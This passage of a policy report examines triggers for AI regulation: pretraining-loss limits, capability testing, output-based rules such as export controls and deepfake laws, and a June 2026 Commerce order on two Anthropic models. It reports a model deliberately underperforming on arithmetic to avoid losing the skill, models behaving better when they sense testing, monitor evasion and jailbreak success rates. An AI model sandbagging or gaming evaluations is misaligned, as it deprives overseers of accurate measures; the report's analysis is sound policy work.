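On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of the perplexity, here 1.15, is the log-perplexity or pretraining loss. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, its perplexity would be 2.24 and its loss 0.80. Lower values are better, so a limit would prohibit going below a certain value.

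According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

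The best reason to use perplexity is that it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, whereas a hacking test can find only hacking. It also does not max out as MMLU did, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. As a trigger, though, it is still a proxy, because the ability it measures, predicting text, is one that few people fear for its own sake.

Altman and Brockman also did not specify in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

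Loss figures from different companies also can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, its loss per token is 0.69, which would break a rule that loss must stay above 0.70, even though the model is no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would largely fix this.

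### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published four days after the OpenAI essay, gives Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomes the idea of shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

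| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's figures, which use a different scale, show a similar reversal. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5, released in September, had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. A limit of 0.24 would have blocked only the weaker model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

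Loss still has some use despite these figures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that large improvements in loss went with large gains in ability over the whole period. A limit on loss might therefore slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate by how much. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

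Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, it could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so they would not notice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might honestly disagree about whether an unusual training objective was evasion or research.

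The remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that had gone through its later training stages together, and scored them for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved better under test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes the point but thinks monitors can improve as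 well.

Much of this argument is against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, which can be stronger than released ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the best model it had released.

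Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do some good, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. Their larger worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If somebody leaked those methods or governments lifted the limit, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without it.

### When a low score hides a strong model

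Even a test of the finished model gives only a lower bound on what it can do. If a model breaks into a test network, it certainly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Whether a model meets a capability trigger therefore depends heavily on how well testers elicit its abilities, and their budget can matter as much as the model.

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows a single attempt would record a 10 percent success rate, but an attacker can make 20 attempts and usually knows when an exploit has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

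Longer reasoning has a similar effect. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published results showing that roughly 100 times as much computing power per problem raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 20 percent to about 80. Anyone setting a legal pass mark would have to specify how much computing power the test allows, then keep raising that amount as computing gets cheaper. Kaplan's own comparison has a version of this problem, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one. Some of the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore come from this difference in testing.

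A model can also gain abilities after it is tested. Customers connect it to search engines, code-running tools and other models, or write software that breaks a long task into steps and checks each one. Developers also continue training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, according to Faisal, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A regulator who tested the first and assumed the result applied to its successors would have been wrong within months. Retesting after every significant change would help, but nobody can retest every modified version that people make of an open-weight model.

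A company that would face new duties above a certain score has a reason to stay just below it. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that general capability scores offer some protection against this, because a company can lower them only by selling a worse product or by lying, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a lie. The argument is persuasive for broad indexes but weaker for a single dangerous skill, since few paying customers would miss the ability to write exploits that evade detection. A developer could also submit a version that refuses such requests. The testers would then be measuring its safeguards, which a thief or a determined user might remove.

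A model may itself make its abilities harder to measure. In experiments that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. The setting was artificial, and arithmetic is harmless. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, and a capability threshold attaches a similar kind of consequence to a high score.

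Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should read a developer's training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. This work takes time and close access. Bearman notes in the Rosen and O'Brien report that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days and does not specify whether the developer must provide a version of the model without refusals.

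## Can a rule be triggered by what a model produces?

A rule triggered by output applies to what a model has produced, such as working malware written by a chatbot or an image that puts a real person's face on a naked body. Tests can miss a model's abilities, but a court can examine the output itself, so nobody has to estimate whether the model could produce it. The rule applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the model or what the model concealed from its testers.

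Many people who oppose regulating models favour regulating their outputs, or what people do with them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wanted lawmakers to regulate these applications rather than the motor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it imposed strict standards on large models without considering whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, writes that American law can already punish some chatbot outputs, such as demonstrably false statements that the constitution does not protect.

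One advantage of regulating harmful outputs is that it doesn't restrict a school that uses a powerful model to mark essays. Another is that the rules still apply when the technology changes. A law against forged intimate pictures works the same way whether the forger used a 2005 photo editor or next year's model. But harm can also depend on how an output is used. The same persuasive paragraph can appear in a novel or in a fraudulent email, so a rule about outputs alone works best where the content is harmful in almost any setting.

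### Controlled information in a chatbot's answer

Export law has covered one kind of output, technical information, for decades. The general chatbot in the earlier example fell outside the control lists because nobody had made it for a weapon, but its answers may fall within them. On the munitions side, eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information required to design, produce, operate or repair a defence article, including blueprints, plans and instructions, as well as software directly related to such an article. The definition depends on content, so a missile schematic is controlled whether a model or an engineer produced it. Commerce's definition of "technology" for dual-use goods works in much the same way.

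Many answers about weapons fall outside these definitions. The munitions rule excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a weapon does. For the Commerce controls, Mayer Brown points out that the statute covers information "necessary" for an item, while the regulations use the narrower word "required". In BIS's example of the product that becomes subject to control at 400 MHz, a chatbot could explain techniques A, B and C to anyone, but an explanation of D or E would be controlled, even though one conversation could easily include all five.

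The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models already produce such material, and its researchers describe the results in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items belong on the munitions list, and asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers used no jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, so a determined adversary would probably get more.

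The test is stronger evidence about the law than about danger. The researchers built nothing from the answers, so they don't know whether the information was accurate, and they present the work as a proof of concept, not a measure of how often models do this. They also kept the categories secret to avoid showing readers where to look, so outsiders can't repeat the test. "Would probably count" is an expert's judgement, not a ruling by the State Department. Accuracy also matters legally, because an incorrect schematic is arguably not information required to build anything, so someone may have to check whether an answer is true before classifying it.

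### Who exports an answer, and to whom?

The exporter is liable for an unlicensed export, but with a chatbot it is not obvious who the exporter is. When an engineer emails drawings to a factory abroad, the engineer or the employer is the exporter. If someone in China asks an American chatbot for the same drawings, that person is the recipient. The Institute's researchers think the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least when it keeps the weights private. Commerce's definition depends on who has authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and the company decides which users to admit and which answers to block. Civil liability is also strict, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company.

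A developer could reply that it controls only the tool. Nobody would normally call the maker of a drafting program the exporter of everything its customers draw. That comparison is weaker when a chatbot supplies the technical knowledge, since a drafting program's customers supply their own. It is stronger when an engineer pastes in a nearly finished design and asks the model to correct one dimension. Neither the State Department nor Commerce has issued authoritative guidance on when a developer counts as the exporter of its model's output.

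According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that each answer could be controlled "technology". This would avoid the difficulty that the company never releases the model, since it plainly releases the answer to the user. But the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. On that reading, a model that can write controlled information exports nothing until it writes some. Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic targeted two models, not particular answers.

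The exclusion for published material covers many answers, since models learn largely from the public internet, but the Institute's researchers give three reasons why it does not cover all of them. A model can combine scattered public facts, or extrapolate from them, to produce guidance that nobody has published. The munitions rules recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and public libraries, so some web pages may not qualify. And an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question. The Canadian law firm Lavery's *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls* warns that a model may also repeat or combine controlled information from its training data.

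The third reason has an odd consequence because BIS generally treats technology as published once someone posts it on a public website. Read literally, this would let a chatbot company free an answer from control by posting it publicly. Doing so would solve the company's legal problem but make the security problem much worse. Releasing a model's weights could have the same effect.

Even when an output is classified correctly, whether it needs a licence also depends on who reads it. An American in Ohio who asks a question and keeps the answer has exported nothing. According to Just Security, the same answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may count as a deemed export if a South African reads it in the United States, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model receives text and perhaps a network address, which users can disguise. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that when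 Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

If a company required a passport from every customer, it would know more about its honest customers, but it would still have to classify the model's answers. An expert can take hours to classify a single answer.

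### A dilemma with three sides

The Institute's researchers conclude that developers have three options, all bad. They could classify each answer as the model writes it, but not reliably. They could block every subject that the lists touch, from aerospace to advanced manufacturing, but that would ruin the model for students, scientists and ordinary firms. Or they could release the model without controls and risk breaking the law.

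A better filter would not easily solve this. Suppose a company's models give 100 million answers a day, 1,000 of which contain controlled information, and its filter correctly classifies 99 percent of the answers that contain such information and 99 percent of those that don't.

| | Controlled answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 999,990 |
| Allowed | 10 | 98,999,010 |

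The filter blocks about 1,000 harmless answers for every controlled one, and still lets through ten violations a day. If the company loosened it to annoy fewer customers, more controlled answers would get through. Real filters also face people trying to beat them. According to one finding, professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 percent of the time.

One proposal is for regulators to stop expecting perfection and instead hold developers to strict standards for the most sensitive technologies, with more flexibility for ordinary dual-use information. Regulators would also consider what foreign models can already provide, because blocking an answer achieves little if a Chinese model gives it freely. Export law already has provisions on foreign availability, but officials apply them to one item at a time, which does not suit a model that can write about thousands of controlled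 items.

This plan is sensible, but it changes the trigger. If regulators accept that some controlled answers will get through, they are judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough rather than penalising each output. They can find that out only by testing, which brings problems of budget and elicitation. The agencies have not said whether they would accept such a plan, and BIS did not mention outputs in the summary of its November 2026 rule.

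The rule is easier to apply inside the companies. A laboratory knows its employees' citizenship and can record everything they ask an unreleased model. Universities and defence contractors already manage the same risk with written technology control plans, which include logging, staff screening and regular audits. But some of the burden falls on safety work. Lawfare reports that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and that showing them certain biological information, even in a San Francisco office, can require an authorisation that takes a month or more.

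### Intimate images

Some outputs, such as intimate images, are much easier to recognise than controlled technical data. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the Act also covers "digital forgeries", meaning deepfakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures. It applies to forgeries made with any software, whether an AI model or a photo editor.

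An ordinary viewer can apply that test in seconds, without any engineering knowledge and without knowing anyone's nationality. But the picture doesn't show other parts of the offence, mainly whether there was consent, but also whether the Act's exception for matters of public concern applies. A website handling thousands of reports a day can't spend months investigating these questions, as a prosecutor can.

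Congress dealt with this by making a platform's duty begin when it receives a valid notice, usually from the person in the picture, who knows whether they consented. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the deadline. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the platform must also remove any copies it can find with reasonable efforts, which makes it harder to evade the rule by reposting the same file. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the process.

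Relying on notices works around the classification problem but makes removals less accurate. A platform is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture after an apparently valid notice, but it risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one. The safe course is to delete whatever someone reports, which could include a genuine news photograph that embarrasses a politician.

The removal duty also applies only to certain services. The definition of a covered platform includes sites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content" (quoted in Nelson Mullins, 2025). A program that makes a picture for one customer is not obviously a forum. If it isn't one, the duty applies where people share the image but not to the generator that produced it. Minnesota tried to fill that gap in 2026 by banning the tools themselves.

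### Orders for synthetic DNA

The other fairly recognisable output is a genetic sequence. AI models can now design proteins, but a design is only a string of letters until somebody makes the corresponding DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialist companies. Before making it, many of these companies compare each sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

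Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this screening in a 2025 paper in *Science*. They used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, then ran more than 70,000 of the resulting sequences through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural versions but missed many of the redesigned ones, and some did far worse than others. After a repair, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that the researchers considered most likely to work.

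The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a prediction. The result still shows how an output trigger can fail even when the output is a precise, machine-readable string. A list describes known dangers, and a design model can produce new versions that are not on it. The repair helped a lot, but suppliers will presumably need another one as design tools improve, much as officials had to keep revising the limits on computer speed.

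DNA screening has an advantage over the rule on intimate images because the supplier sees the order before making the dangerous DNA, and can call the customer or refuse. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and the supplier needs no access to that model. Screening offers no protection if the customer has a machine that can make the DNA or finds a supplier that does not screen.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

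The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, is a further obstacle for American lawmakers, and it affects outputs more than any other trigger. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect its protection to vary with what a rule regulates. Hardware is not protected. Model weights probably aren't either, because they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. Text that a person generates with a model is probably protected, as an amplified form of that person's own speech.

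Two other arguments lead to the same conclusion. The Supreme Court has long held that people have a right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on that right and also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that no human intends to say what a model writes. His objection has some force when a model acts largely alone, but it is less convincing when a user asks for a campaign speech, edits it and reads it out.

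If outputs are speech, the wording of a rule matters a great deal, because courts apply strict scrutiny to rules based on content. The government must then have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than it needs to. Rules that ignore content, such as limits on the time or place of speech, face an easier test. Mark and Scher illustrate the difference with a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements, which is based on content, and a ban on televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m., which is not. A rule triggered by a model's output is nearly always based on content, because somebody has to look at what the model produced to know whether the rule applies.

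Some content, including defamation, has no protection, so a state can punish it much more easily. Mark and Scher think instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech, but that courts could uphold a narrow restriction on them. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Helping someone make a biological weapon is considerably closer to violence than teaching conflict resolution is.

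Requiring permission before a model may answer raises a harder problem, known as prior restraint. Judges presume that the government acts unlawfully when it blocks publication in advance. In a rare exception in 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The article's author had pieced the secret together largely from unclassified sources, which is close to what the Law Reform Institute fears from chatbots. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The encryption dispute in *Bernstein* also ended without a binding ruling.

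Licensing schemes can be lawful if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and if a court can review their decisions. Those conditions would be hard to meet in export licensing for a chatbot, because its users expect an answer in seconds.

Recent cases over deepfakes have gone in different directions.

| State law | What it covers | Position |
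|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2023) | Spreading election deepfakes without the depicted person's consent | In force during a lawsuit, under a February 2026 ruling |
| California | Election deepfakes | Blocked on free-speech grounds |
| Montana | Campaign deepfakes without a disclosure | Enforcement restricted in September 2026 |
| Minnesota (2026) | Tools that let users make fake nude images | Suspended in October 2026 during a lawsuit |

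Minnesota's election law is the only one in the table still in effect, and no court has yet upheld it on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the law, which applies within 90 days before an election to people who know, or should know, that the item is a deepfake. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the appeals court refused to suspend the law because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask. Fortune (2026) contrasts that outcome with what happened to California's law.

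Montana's experience is more discouraging for lawmakers because its law required disclosure of deepfakes rather than banning them, according to *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026). *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the judge still found the law likely to be unconstitutional, and that it covered negative political advertisements. A rule for negative advertisements treats criticism differently from praise.

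xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, persuaded an appeals court to suspend Minnesota's ban on tools that "nudify" photos, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind, such as knowledge, an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The answer would affect output rules generally, because no employee reads most of what a model produces.

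Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI died by suicide, his family sued the company, and in May 2025 a federal judge declined to decide the question so early in the case. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the judge allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but also let the family proceed with claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed it. A Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law in another lawsuit, over false statements ChatGPT made about the radio host Mark Walters, and ruled for OpenAI.

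The product claims may avoid part of the speech problem. A court can treat a harmful answer as one piece of evidence that a company designed or tested its chatbot badly, without declaring the words illegal. The company would then be liable for the quality of its product.

### Acting after the output exists

Most laws punish people after they have done something, and the threat of punishment deters others. An output rule can work the same way. A developer that expects to pay damages for every defamatory answer has a good reason to prevent them, and the damages can compensate the victim. Requiring a licence to build models would be a disproportionate response to a false statement about a radio host, so defenders of regulating harms have a strong case here.

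Compensation works less well when nobody can reverse the harm. Even if a website removes a forged picture within 48 hours of a complaint, classmates may already have saved it. Technical information is even harder to take back, because a government cannot make a foreign engineer forget an answer and may never learn that the engineer received it. Just Security notes that a person who questions a public model leaves little independent evidence, unlike a smuggler who ships a crate. A large enough disaster could also cost more than any developer could pay, which weakens the deterrent against the worst harms.

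Developers can act earlier by checking each answer before the user sees it. A legislature could require such a filter, but it would have to choose which models to cover before they produced anything harmful. It would therefore have to base that choice on a model's tested abilities, its training compute or the company that runs it, rather than on its output.

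## What did the June 2026 order against two Claude models control?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by sending their developer, Anthropic, a letter that named them. The department did not set a compute limit, publish a test score or classify any answers. The order lasted 18 days, and lawyers and members of Congress struggled to work out what it controlled. It could have been the models' weights, customers' access to the running models, or the dangerous answers the models could give.

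### Three letters

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 out of the United States, moving either model between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's staff. The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

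The letter to Anthropic applied to foreign nationals everywhere, but is-informed letters are usually much narrower. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with public restrictions.

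Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

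### The government's account and the company's

Both sides agree that someone had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was.

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from the former White House adviser David Sacks. He said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had demonstrated the problem, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official told reporters that the company had brought the order on itself by the way it responded,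 according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence. The government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so recalling a model over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard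 applied to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

Neither side published enough evidence for an outsider to judge how serious the problem was. Their accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because Anthropic was describing what the demonstration had produced, while the officials were worried about what somebody might produce next. Anthropic also said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

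### The two powers Lutnick cited

Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, one of the two provisions in the letter, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence agency will get it. The provision covers any item subject to the regulations, listed or not, so BIS did not need to rely on its unenforced entry for model weights.

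The provision concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter applied worldwide, so it covered a Canadian accountant equally. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. BIS could reply that country limits do little for an online service, because a Chinese officer can open an account through a third country far more easily than he can import chips. That is a fair argument for restricting customers worldwide, but a less persuasive reason to cut off a British engineer in Anthropic's own office.

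The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House then wrote to Lutnick, asking whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the statute's next paragraph and on what basis he could have skipped it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

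Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, he explained, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That may explain the lack of review under the military-intelligence provision, which relies on such letters, but it doesn't explain why the process for emerging technologies did not apply.

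### If the order controlled weights

Lutnick's letter required licences for the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and "Claude Fable 5 Model". Rozenshtein sets out three possible readings of this requirement, and who needs a licence depends heavily on which one applies.

| Person | Control on weights | Control on access | Control on dangerous outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British engineer in San Francisco who works on the weights | Covered, if weights count as technology | Covered | Covered when an answer contains controlled information |
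| Canadian customer in Toronto | Not covered | Covered | Covered when an answer contains controlled information |
| Indian student in Ohio on a visa | Not covered | Covered | Covered when an answer contains controlled information |
| American customer in Ohio | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A control on weights is an artifact trigger. Rozenshtein considers it the cleanest fit with export law because the weights are the technology itself. Customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and never receive a copy of the weights, so the control would affect only foreign staff who handle them and anyone who wanted to send a copy abroad.

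This reading has gaps too. The deemed export rule does not cover the engineer either if weights are more like object code than technology. If they are technology, they must be "required" for some controlled item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify one. The regulations' definition of technology does include "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone trained a system like Fable 5.

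The exclusion for published software seems unlikely to have covered Fable 5, though Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the order that way because the model was so widely available. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them could download it or pass it on.

The practical objection is stronger. A control on weights would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model while the company was trying to repair its safeguards, but it would not have stopped an intelligence officer with an ordinary account from using the model, which was the danger Lutnick had described.

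### If the order controlled access

Anthropic read the letter as covering any use of the models by a foreign national. This reading fits the government's concern far better, because an attacker needs a model's capabilities and has no particular need to own the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the problem for export law: "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

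This reading has the least legal support. Under BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud software, remote use is not an export if the customer receives neither technology nor source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when it restricted the two models. An agency can change its interpretation, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to do it.

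For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "releases" the model by letting them use it. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" may not be enough to count as a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees an answer, but not the weights, architecture or source code.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were doing this.

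But BIS excludes object code from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct something like the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model should not make a chat a controlled release.

The analogy covers only foreigners in the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the advisory opinions matter more for the customer in Toronto. The distillation argument also proves less than Commerce would need. It might justify capping the number of questions each customer can ask, or checking accounts that seem to be collecting data, but a Canadian accountant who asks a few questions a day is not copying the model.

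In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already under its rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS now lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. When BIS restricted rented computing time in November 2026, it attached the licence requirement to the chips in the data centre, which may have avoided the same dispute over its authority.

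Sanctions law is more often used to control services. The Treasury already bans the supply of certain cloud services to Russia under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that statute protects "informational materials" from control, and the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which export control officials can use to issue a quick order to a single company. So neither body of law clearly allows a quick order to a single company that controls a service.

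### If the order controlled outputs

Rozenshtein thinks the government was clearly trying to control particular outputs, such as answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. A rule triggered by outputs avoids the argument about release and would affect almost no one. The student in Ohio could use Fable 5 to revise for an exam, and Anthropic would need a licence only if an answer contained controlled information.

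Lutnick's letter is hard to read this way. It does not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone develop. The models also had not yet written most of the answers in question when the letter arrived, so a ban on all use again controlled only potential access, as Harvard Law Review notes.

The hacking-tool entries would have been little help because they do not cover finished exploits. Unless the munitions rules applied, a foreign customer could have obtained a working exploit from Fable 5 without a licence.

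Commerce could still have defended the order as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers, cutting off foreign users was the only way to be sure none received them. Rozenshtein observes that this defence depends on how well the filters worked, which was the fact in dispute.

### A name in place of a definition

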